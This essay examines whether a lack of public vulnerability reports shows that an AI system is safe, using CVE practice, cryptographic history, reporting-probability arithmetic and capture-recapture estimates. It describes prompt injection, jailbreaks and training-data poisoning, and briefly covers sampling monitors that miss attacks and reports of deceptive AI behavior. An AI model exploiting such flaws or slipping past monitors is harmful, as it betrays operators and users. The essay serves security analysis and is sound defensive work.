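# Security through obscurity in AI: do fewer public reports of vulnerabilities mean fewer attacks?

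## What counts as an AI vulnerability, an attack and a public report

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works, or of its flaws, to keep it safe. The debate over it began in cryptography, spread to software engineering, and now includes artificial intelligence. Many AI models are closed, meaning that their developers sell access through a service and keep the trained parameters (the weights) secret. Anyone can download and test the weights of an open-weight model. Some governments also restrict what researchers may publish about security flaws. Both kinds of secrecy can reduce what outsiders read about a system's weaknesses, but they may not reduce attacks.

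Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI assistants to sort its incoming mail. Over two years, researchers have published forty flaws in the first, most of them with fixes, but nobody has published any in the second. The second product may be sounder, but there would also be no published flaws if nobody had ever tested it, if its maker forbade testers to publish, or if intruders had been reading patients' letters for a year without anyone noticing.

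### Four things that a count can confuse

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its operator meant to prevent, whether or not anyone has used it. An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in a deployed system, whether or not it succeeds. An incident is an event in which a system caused or suffered harm or unauthorized access. A public report is a description of any of these that outsiders can read.

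The 2025 version of *Mind the Gap*, a position paper on AI security reporting by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, takes similar definitions from ordinary cybersecurity, but its definition of an incident also covers events that only potentially endanger a system and what testers find in exercises. A database that used this definition would hold more incidents than one that records only actual harm, even if attackers' activity were the same.

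A flaw in GitLab, a platform on which companies store code and discuss it in tickets called issues, shows that a vulnerability can be publicly reported without a known attack. The flaw allowed an attacker to extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, such flaws arise because software puts outside text and the developer's instructions into one prompt, and the language model fails to distinguish them. The flaw was present from version 16.0 until GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5 and two parallel releases. The public entry, CVE-2024-3303, is dated 13 February 2025. The copy in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency,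 of "Exploitation: none".

So GitLab had a vulnerability, and later a public report, with no known attack. CISA's "none" means that CISA had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, which doesn't rule out that someone had. If someone had planted instructions and the model had not followed them, that would have been an attack without an incident. If the model had followed them and leaked a ticket whose owner never found out, that would have been an incident without a public report. The reporting probability is the chance that an attack leads to a public report, and outsiders seldom know it.

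### Flaws around the model and flaws in its behavior

The servers, plug-ins and agent tools around a model are ordinary software and have bugs like any other. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a command injection flaw, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists it as CVE-2025-54795, fixed in version 1.0.20. Loading a model can also be dangerous. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of the pickle file format, which can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Converting the model to a safe format removes the risk. Flaws like these are in specific parts of the code, so a developer can fix them and release a new version, and users can check whether they have it.

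Flaws in a model's behavior lie in how it responds to input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Prompt injection and data leakage also belong in this category. As an example of leakage, Bieringer and colleagues cite a case in which a particular string made a language model repeat sensitive training data. Someone who can add material to a training set can also poison it, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger.

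These flaws often have no patch, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Bieringer and colleagues point out that attackers have dozens, sometimes hundreds, of methods for computing a harmful change to an input, and that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Some defenses hold up on smaller models, but for most large ones, testing a defense becomes an arms race to find the inputs it doesn't cover. A company can train its model to refuse a reported jailbreak and still not know how many rewordings of it still work.

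A version number doesn't help much either. The same attack generally works on many models, so a notice naming one version of one product would leave users of other products uninformed or falsely reassured. The operator of a hosted model can also change its weights or filters without customers seeing a new version number.

It is even less clear who is responsible for a vulnerability. Suppose the hospital's assistant runs on an open-weight model that a second company adapted for medicine and a third built into a mail program. If it starts leaking letters, the cause might be in the original training data, the adapted weights or the mail program's prompts. Bieringer and colleagues write that it may be impossible to prove which, and that even within a single company, teams tend to assume security is another team's job.

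NVIDIA concludes from much the same facts that models should almost never get their own entries in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, the numbered public record of software vulnerabilities. It compares a jailbroken model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. On this view, an entry should help users find and fix a specific problem, and "all models are open to this family of attacks" doesn't. NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, because they are a specific artifact that users can identify and avoid.

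As a vendor, NVIDIA has an obvious interest in where blame is placed, but the CVE program's own AI working group also places most issues in the applications of models, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group was then drafting guidance on which cases of prompt injection should get a CVE number. The GitLab flaw did get one, and it was in a product with releases that users could update.

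There is a decent case for treating flaws in AI models as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid deciding whether to assign a CVE entry on the type of technology alone, recommend an entry whether or not a fix exists, and favor assigning one in cases of doubt. They define a vulnerability partly as a set of behaviors that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Whether a jailbreak qualifies then depends largely on whether a model's training to refuse, say, bomb recipes is a security policy. OpenAI (2025) calls jailbreaks a matter of model safety and leaves them out of its CVE policy. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, counts manipulation into unsafe outputs as a security matter, alongside unauthorized access.

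The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its own members on which cases deserve an entry and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). Companies also differ. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found 14 mentions of prompt injection and 11 of jailbreaks, while one vendor, Skyscanner, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". If everyone followed NVIDIA's rule, a purchasing officer would find no CVE entries for a model that is easy to jailbreak.

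### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the secrets of a closed model

In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six conditions for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and devices. The key is separate; it stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it. He argued that the system could not depend on secrecy because too many people in an army have to carry its parts, and any battle might expose them to the enemy.

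Kerckhoffs also thought his contemporaries trusted bad ciphers because France had closed its *cabinets noirs*, the state offices that opened and decoded other people's letters, and nobody was doing serious work on codebreaking any more. He tells how a coded dispatch reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer had the text within hours. The story shows how a cipher can be trusted simply because nobody has tried to break it, though one anecdote in a polemic can't show how common weak ciphers were.

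Claude Shannon built the same condition into his mathematics in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". He gave two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. The first is that ignorance of the method can be counted as part of the key. Uncertainty among three equally likely methods only triples the possibilities, whereas the choice of alphabet in a simple substitution cipher multiplies them by 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Even that many possibilities can't protect a long message, since Shannon estimated that only one solution remains after about 30 letters of English. His second answer is that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because one must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

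Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Under this principle, a design must stay secure if it is published, but designers don't have to publish it.

A closed model has several secrets. Its weights are secret, so outsiders can't run the model on their own machines to search for bad inputs. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the filters that screen inputs and outputs are usually secret too. These are all parts of the design, and Kerckhoffs held that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known. A company can rewrite a leaked system prompt in an afternoon, but it can't recall stolen weights. The operator also keeps its records of past failures and its logs, which may be the only trace of an attempted attack. Hiding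 these records has little effect on the design but makes it much harder for outsiders to judge. Releasing the weights removes only the first of these secrets, since a company that runs an open-weight model can still hide its prompts, filters and logs. Whether such secrecy protects a model depends on what an attacker can learn without access to the secrets.

### From a finding to a CVE entry

Most published flaws are made public through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. The maker checks the report (OpenAI aims to acknowledge one within three business days) and asks the finder to keep the flaw secret while it works on a fix. If the flaw qualifies, a CVE Numbering Authority reserves a number for it. That authority is often the maker itself, which decides first under the CVE Program's rules. If the flaw is already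 public and the maker declines or doesn't act within 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body. Once a fix is ready, the maker and finder agree on a date, the maker publishes an advisory, and the CVE entry follows. The entry is not allowed to be the first public disclosure of a flaw, so the CVE list contains only flaws that someone has already decided to publish.

A finding can be lost at any stage before it becomes a public report. The finder may sell it or forget it, and the maker may decide that it isn't a vulnerability. OpenAI generally reserves CVE numbers only for flaws in software it distributes, not for those on its own servers. This is partly reasonable, since customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own machines. But the CVE Program has a tag for entries that concern only hosted services, so leaving these flaws out is OpenAI's choice. Under such a policy, a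 product that exists only as a service will probably have few CVE entries, however secure or insecure it is.

The number of entries can also rise for reasons that have little to do with attackers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the researcher Jerry Gamblin put the average at 174 new entries a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), he attributed part of the growth to more organizations reporting. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number that adversaries use.

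### Two claims to test

One claim is that closed or politically constrained research settings hide flaws without removing them. If that is right, independent testers with proper access to a system that has few or no publicly reported flaws should find about as many as they do in rival systems with many reports, and later investigations should find attacks that nobody published at the time. If secrecy keeps attackers out, testers may still find flaws, but the investigations should find few unpublished attacks.

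The other claim is that a lack of public reports can sometimes be evidence of safety. A cipher deserves some trust if skilled people have tried openly for decades to break it, knowing that success would make them famous, and all have failed. The same could hold for an AI system if capable people looked for flaws, would have recognized one, and were free to publish it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, so a lack of reports should count for less with a new product than with an old one. The hospital's purchasing officer would do better to ask the second maker who has tested the product, and on what terms, than how many flaws anyone has published.

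## What a count of reports can show about the number of attacks

An attack has to get through at least three stages before outsiders can read about it. Someone has to notice that something unusual happened, work out that an attack on the AI system was the cause, and then publish the finding. This gives a simple formula:

expected reports = attacks × chance of detection × chance of recognizing the cause × chance of disclosure

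Each chance applies only to attacks that got through the stage before, so the chance of disclosure is the share of recognized attacks that someone publishes. The three chances multiplied together are the reporting probability. Here is how the formula works out over a year for two hypothetical systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Detected | 20 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
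| Recognized as attacks | 10 (50% of those) | 24 (80% of those) |
| Disclosed, so expected reports | 1 (10% of those) | 12 (50% of those) |
| Reporting probability | 0.001 | 0.12 |

System A has ten times as many attacks as System B and a twelfth of the reports. This kind of reversal happens whenever the reporting probabilities differ by a larger factor than the attack numbers do. Here the probabilities differ by a factor of 120 and the attacks by a factor of 10. Someone who sees only the counts, 1 and 12, can't tell which system had more attacks. (Nor would the attack numbers settle which product is sounder. System A may draw more attacks simply because more hospitals use it.)

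Real values for these chances are scarce. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies criminologists' idea of a "dark figure" of unrecorded crime to AI. It notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases that became public. If monitors choose samples at random and recognize any part of an attack in the samples they check, they have a 20% chance of catching an attack that takes up one sample and an 89% chance of catching one spread over ten. Longer attacks would then make up a larger share of reports than of actual attacks.

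It is no easier to measure how often people recognize and disclose incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on the social network X for cases of deceptive AI behavior, warns that less technical users may not recognize such behavior as worth mentioning, and that confidentiality may stop professional developers from sharing transcripts. It concludes that without the AI developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can determine how many cases go unreported.

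### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, divide the same path into six filters. If an intruder hides instructions in an email and the hospital's assistant forwards a patient's letter to a stranger, someone has to notice that the letter was sent (detection) and that the AI system sent it, rather than a clerk (attribution). A log of the event has to be made and kept (recording), and it has to reach someone who reports it (disclosure). Then a database has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

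The formula above combines recording and disclosure into a single chance of disclosure. Capture and scope matter only when someone counts entries in a database instead of looking for public reports wherever they appear.

The pass rates of the filters multiply, so moderate differences at each filter can produce a very large difference in the share of cases reported, even if nobody is deliberately hiding them. If each of the six filters lets through 70% of cases, 12% reach the database, which is System B's reporting probability. If each lets through 32%, about one case in a thousand reaches the database, which is System A's reporting probability.

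Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how small the reported fraction can be. They looked for conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, had two matching cases. They extrapolated from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations. The estimate is rough, and this kind of harm is private and seldom makes the news. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still have missed almost all of these conversations.

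A count of reports can miss most cases just because victims don't report them. The same paper cites research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, that found only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That implies about 20 victims for every one who complained. This ratio can't be used to estimate attacks on AI systems, but a person who has lost money to fraud is probably more likely to notice than a hospital whose letters someone has copied.

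### More use, more harm or more reporting

Even if every incident were reported, a raw count wouldn't measure danger. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count combines how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often each use leads to harm. They can separate these for self-driving cars, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of the miles its cars drive. Recorded crashes rose by a factor of 1.9, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose by an estimated factor of 3.3, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4.

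For cyberattacks, the paper has neither complete reporting nor a measure of exposure comparable to miles traveled. It looked at large financial firms in the annual breach reports of Verizon, a telecommunications company that collects cases from investigators, insurers and police. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year after. Mengesha and colleagues read this as noise and a change in who sent cases to Verizon, not as a fall in attacks. Recorded breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 over the same period, and in roughly 70% of them the size of the firm was unknown, so a few dozen large firms could easily have moved in or out of the count.

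Failed attacks hardly appear in these figures. At the large firms, 87% of the recorded incidents in the earlier year and 96% in the later one were confirmed breaches. It is unlikely that nearly every attack on a bank succeeded. More likely, firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly when data has leaked, which is also the paper's explanation. Deliberate attacks are difficult for the whole method, as its designers admit, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attempts go unreported.

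They therefore refused to say whether such attacks had become more or less harmful. Their procedure ranks evidence in four tiers. The best is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by an estimate combined from several partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. An analyst who saw one report about a product and knew only that its reporting probability lay between System A's and System B's would have to abstain, because that report could represent anywhere from about 8 to 1,000 attacks.

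The factor of 100 is a convention, and a range with a factor of 50 wouldn't be much more useful to a hospital. Still, the rule prevents the common mistake of treating missing data as evidence of no harm. Someone who abstains can still use the existing reports to set a minimum. If a database holds ten genuine, separate cases, at least ten occurred.

The success rate among reported attacks may also differ from the rate among all attacks. Suppose 60 of 100 reported attacks succeeded. If those 100 are half of all attacks, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all the unreported attacks failed, to 80%, if they all succeeded. If 90% of attacks went unreported, the range is 6% to 96%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using them on AI incident data. It also recommends asking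 the companies that run AI systems for records of near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they took effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for collecting these records, but AI in health care has no equally standard system.

### What zero reports can show

If the reporting probability p is known, a count of zero reports gives an upper bound on the expected number of attacks, N. If reports follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, the chance of seeing no reports is e^(−Np). This chance falls to 5% when Np reaches about 3, so the 95% upper bound on N is about 3/p. For a year without reports, the bound is about 25 attacks at System B's reporting probability of 0.12 and 3,000 at System A's 0.001.

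Medical researchers use the same arithmetic and call it the "rule of three". If none of n patients in a trial has a given side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/n, so a trial of 1,500 patients with no cases suggests a rate below 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize such trials, adds that a reader who sees zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

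A drug trial has a big advantage over a collection of public reports, because its doctors follow a known number of patients. Once a drug is on sale, its makers and regulators also receive spontaneous reports from anyone who chooses to send one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to judge how common a side effect is. Public reports about AI systems are much more like these spontaneous reports than like a trial.

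*Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's population answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there, assuming they answered truthfully. If only 10% answer and none reports one, the survey is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare.

Bayes's rule can be used to measure how strongly an absence of reports favors one number of attacks over another. The prior odds are multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a product had either 10 or 1,000 attacks last year. With p at 0.001, the chance of no reports is 99% after 10 attacks and 37% after 1,000, so seeing no reports multiplies the odds in favor of the lower number by only about 2.7. A purchasing officer who had thought 1,000 attacks four times as likely as 10 should still think 1,000 more likely, at about 60%.

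With p at 0.12, the chance of silence is 30% after 10 attacks and practically nil after 1,000. The formula gives odds of about 4 × 10⁵¹ to 1 in favor of 10 attacks. Those odds aren't believable, because they depend on p being exactly right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that reporting has broken down completely, perhaps because a lawyer has forbidden the security team to publish anything. Then the chance of silence is at least 1% however many attacks there were, and the odds fall to about 31 to 1. That is still good evidence, but its strength now depends almost entirely on how sure the officer is that reports would have come out.

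A year without reports is sometimes better evidence about the reporting than about the attacks. Suppose the officer has good reason to expect about 100 attacks a year on a popular product, but thinks the probability that an attack is reported is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.001. The chance of a year with no reports is about 6 in a million if the probability is 0.12, and about 90% if it is 0.001. After such a year, the officer should conclude that the reporting is bad. This conclusion could be wrong if the expected 100 attacks is itself a guess, so the method works best for products that resemble others whose attack numbers someone has measured.

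The Poisson model also assumes that each attack becomes public independently of the others, which is often false. One group might make a hundred attempts with the same method, and the operator will probably either notice the method or miss all hundred. The ceiling of 25 in the well-monitored case then applies to campaigns rather than attempts. With a hundred attempts per campaign, it would allow 2,500 attempts.

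### Estimating unseen attacks from overlapping lists

Someone who doesn't know the reporting probability can sometimes estimate the number of attacks from the overlap between two lists. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, they infer that they tagged about a fifth of the population. The method is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large body of code.

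Suppose an insurer lists 40 attacks on a product, a news archive lists 30, and 6 attacks are on both lists. The insurer listed 6 of the archive's 30 attacks, or 20%. If the lists are independent, the insurer's 40 attacks should be about 20% of the total, so there were about 200. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of attacks on both, here 40 × 30 / 6. Together the lists contain 64 different attacks, so about 136 are on neither.

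With an overlap this small, a slightly different count would change the estimate a lot. Four shared attacks instead of six would have given 300, and eight would have given 150.

Copying does more damage, because it always lowers the estimate. Suppose the archive's editors read the insurer's newsletter and add ten attacks that they had missed. The archive now has 40 entries, of which 16 are also on the insurer's list, and the formula gives 40 × 40 / 16 = 100. The two lists still contain the same 64 attacks between them, but the estimate has halved. It falls because a larger overlap normally indicates that the lists cover more of the attacks, whereas ten of these shared entries were simply copied from one list to the other.

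Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", comparing them to fish that a biologist sets aside from the first net and drops into the second. To test the size of the effect, they simulated a population of 200,000 people and three lists, with some people passed on from two of the lists to the third. When they assumed the lists were independent, they estimated a population of about 154,000.

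More elaborate models can allow for links between lists, but it's often impossible to tell from the data which model is right. Jones and colleagues used records of 192,551 users of heroin or crack cocaine in England, from lists of people in treatment, arrested for possession or on probation. The police and probation services refer people to treatment, so the lists aren't independent. Four models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual procedure for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, which is more than three times the published estimate and which experts considered infeasible.

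They advise choosing sources that don't pass cases to each other, or recording where each entry came from and when. For AI incidents, this would mean noting whether a news story came from a victim, a court filing, a company announcement or another news story. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies based on French health records, recommends using at least three lists, because researchers can't tell from only two whether the lists depend on each other. It found only one study that had used three.

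The estimate can also be too high, if being on one list makes an attack less likely to be on the other. If the archive's editors skip any attack that the insurer has already publicized, so that only two attacks appear on both lists, the formula gives 600.

The estimate also assumes that every attack has the same chance of getting on a list. Suppose that of 1,000 attacks, 100 were loud (they crashed a service, say) and 900 quietly copied data. If the insurer finds 40 of the loud attacks and the archive independently finds 30, they should have about 12 in common. The estimate would then be about 100 attacks, which leaves out the 900 quiet ones.

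A study of deaths at sea has to deal with several of these problems at once. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used data on 1,562 fatal incidents between 2014 and 2025, which a team at the International Organization for Migration had collected from UN bodies, governments, charities and the media. Using a model that allows for links between the sources, such as news stories based on government press releases, they estimate that the true number of incidents is between 2,170 and 2,952. They also found that incidents with more deaths were more likely to be recorded, so the missing ones are mostly small.

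The estimate is limited because one team gathered all of those records. If the team had already learned of a shipwreck from the UN, it might not have recorded a newspaper story about it, which would make the sources appear to overlap less than they did. Zens and Sigman therefore say that they are estimating what this particular database missed. Editors of AI incident databases also collect stories from elsewhere, so estimates based on those databases would need the same caution.

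For AI systems, I think the worst problem lies further upstream, and no amount of care with the lists removes it.

The insurer and the archive can learn only of attacks that someone detected. System A's operators detected 20 of 1,000 attacks, so even two independent lists would give an estimate of at most 20. Capture-recapture can correct for attacks that are missing for reasons that differ between the lists, but not for undetected attacks, which can't reach any list.

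The method is even less reliable for vulnerabilities than for attacks. The number of attacks in a past year is fixed, even if nobody knows it. But Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that there is no reason to think the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice. If that is right, two teams that find mostly the same flaws in a model have shown that they search alike, and perhaps that the easy flaws are running out. For jailbreaks, the overlap also depends on whether the teams count two rewordings of a prompt as one flaw or two.

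### When a falling count means fewer attacks

Comparing one year with the next is easier than estimating a total, because a constant error cancels out. If the same share of attacks, say 5%, becomes public in both years and reports fall by half, attacks have probably fallen by about half. This inference doesn't require knowing the share. Mengesha and colleagues compare periods on this basis, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

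Reports can fall while attacks rise if a smaller share of attacks is reported. Suppose attacks double from 100 to 200 while the reporting probability drops from 10% to 4%. Reports then fall from 10 to 8. A new confidentiality clause could cause such a drop, and so could a state restriction on what researchers publish, like the one China introduced in 2021. The people who run a database can also change how they collect reports without any outside pressure. The migration team in Zens and Sigman's study relied mainly on media reports and one set of arrival records until 2017, then added more sources and dedicated staff.

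The attackers can change the reporting probability too. If they get better at hiding, an operator with the same monitors and publication policy will detect a smaller share of attacks, and its reports will fall. The operator can check for this by regularly running its own test attacks and counting how many the monitors catch, but this only measures detection of the kinds of attack its testers think of.

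An analyst also needs to know how much people used the system. If half the customers leave, attacks may fall by half even if the product hasn't improved. A drop in reports is much stronger evidence of a real improvement if use has doubled and monitoring has stayed the same.

Evidence that attacks have fallen is much stronger if independent sources agree. If an operator's logs, insurance claims and the attacks that outsiders record on decoy systems all show a fall, a change in one company's publicity would not easily explain it. But if all the sources get their cases from the company's announcements, their agreement is not additional evidence.

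Small counts need particular care because they can change a lot by chance. Even if the true rate of reports stayed the same, a difference at least as large as a fall from 12 to 5, in either direction, would occur about one time in seven.

### When a rising count means more searching

A rise in reports can come from better detection rather than more attacks. If System A's operator improves its monitoring so that it detects 30% of attacks instead of 2%, and nothing else changes, the expected number of reports goes from 1 to 15. The system's public record then looks far worse, even though it still faces 1,000 attacks and its operator has a better chance of stopping them.

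*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their models are biased because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that scan software for flaws. An organization that runs five overlapping scanners will show worse raw figures than one that runs a single scanner well.

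Repetition can also inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's collection of AI incidents for US cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm, and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that public attention will increase the number of reported incidents as AI use grows, and that coverage of individual incidents will decline later as AI becomes routine. A count based on news stories could therefore rise for several years and then fall, even if the number of attacks per user stayed the same.

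## When secrecy protects a system and when it only hides its flaws

A company that hides its product's flaws will usually have fewer public reports of them. It may also have fewer attacks, because attackers have to find the flaws themselves. But hiding flaws also slows down the people who would have helped fix them, so the product may be no harder to attack than if the company had published everything.

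### Why openness can help attackers and defenders equally

In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under the usual assumptions about software reliability, closing a system hinders attackers and defenders equally. He calls a system closed if its flaws are harder to find, for instance because the source code is secret.

Testers find the easy bugs first, and each later bug takes longer. Suppose a bug has a small chance ε of showing up in any one test. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−εt). If developers fix every bug as soon as someone finds it, the expected number of bugs that the next test will hit is a sum over all the bugs:

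E(t) = sum of ε × e^(−εt)

The result depends on how many bugs there are of each difficulty. In a large program that people have tested for a long time, the number of bugs with a hit rate near ε is roughly k/ε, where k is a constant that reflects the quality of the original code. This means there are about as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000. The sum then becomes an integral with a simple answer:

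E(t) ≈ ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

So testers have to double their total hours to halve the failure rate.

Now suppose the company withholds the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find, for its own testers as well as for attackers. The testers' t hours are worth only t/λ hours of open testing, so they leave more bugs behind. But attackers also need λ times as long to hit any of the remaining bugs:

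E(t) = (1/λ) × k/(t/λ) = k/t

The λ cancels out. For example, let k be 10 and λ be 4, and suppose both systems have had 10,000 hours of testing. An attacker on the open system finds a bug about every 1,000 hours. The closed system has had the equivalent of only 2,500 hours of testing, so an attacker with its source code would find a bug about every 250 hours. Without the source code, the attacker needs four times as long, which is also 1,000 hours.

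The formula implies, though, that the open system's testers would have found about 14 more bugs (k × ln λ). If both companies published everything their testers found, the closed system would have the shorter list, even though the two were equally hard to attack. After a leak, the closed system would be easier to attack than the open one, because the time attackers need would fall from 1,000 hours to 250.

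Secrecy does help if the company's testers can see the source code and the attackers can't. If all 10,000 hours of testing are done with the source code and only the attackers work without it, the attackers need 4,000 hours. This is roughly the position of an AI developer that tests its model with full access to the weights and sells it only through a service. Anderson thought the advantage would soon disappear in ordinary software, because tens of thousands of outside testers do far more work than a few dozen insiders, even if λ is as high as 100. For example, 50 insiders working 2,000 hours each do 100,000 hours of testing. At λ = 100, 50,000 outsiders match that after 200 hours each. But the outsiders' work improves the product only if they report what they find, and a developer that forbids outside testing loses the help of those who obey.

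### What breaks the symmetry

In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson complained that people had misread the theorem as a claim that openness makes no difference in practice. The theorem assumes that there are many independent and identically distributed bugs, which people find at random and developers fix at once. It is useful for showing which departures from these assumptions matter.

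Secrecy can hide slow repairs and take away the pressure to make them. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes which found that the company fixed operating system bugs the eighth time someone reported them. His own team found that makers of security products often kept quiet about bugs until bad publicity forced them to ship a patch. One vendor spent its nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. The US government also prefers to hear about some flaws first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while.

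Some factors favor closed systems. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open source code to see whether it applies, but testing it against a closed program takes more work. Open source volunteers also tend to fix what annoys them, so they are unlikely to give the smartcard drivers in Linux as much attention as an enemy government might.

Very rare bugs favor the attacker whether or not the system is open. If a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker found.

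If flaws are related, finding one makes it easier to find others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they quickly found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective. For most of those 20 years, the absence of published attacks was evidence only that nobody outside had been looking. (It also shows that publishing one flaw can help attackers find the next.)

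Who does the testing also matters. Anderson thinks evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany no longer had a legal way to watch it, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. A clean report from a paid evaluator is weaker evidence of security than a failed attempt by a few hundred people with that kind of motivation.

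His own comparison of Windows and Linux has the same weakness as any argument from counts. Both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should therefore have had much more testing. He concludes that Linux made up the difference through better code or better testing. That may be right, but it assumes that the number of reports measures reliability. If Linux users were more willing to report bugs, as he suggests elsewhere in the paper, similar counts would not show that the two systems were similarly reliable.

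### First attacks and repeated attacks

Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, used military defense to explain when secrecy helps. A pit covered with leaves is a good defense against the first intruder, but it is much less useful once he has seen it and useless once he has told his friends. Hiding a defense therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it, and can't share what they learn.

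Software usually meets none of these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An intruder with only one copy would be taking a serious risk, but a hacker can get more copies, try each way in, and post the one that works on the internet.

His 2004 version of the model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, considers how much a disclosure would help each side:

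| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already out | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh one against the other |

The model doesn't quantify "a lot". *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) called the paper great but only "semi-mathematical", since the model ranks its factors as high or low without numbers.

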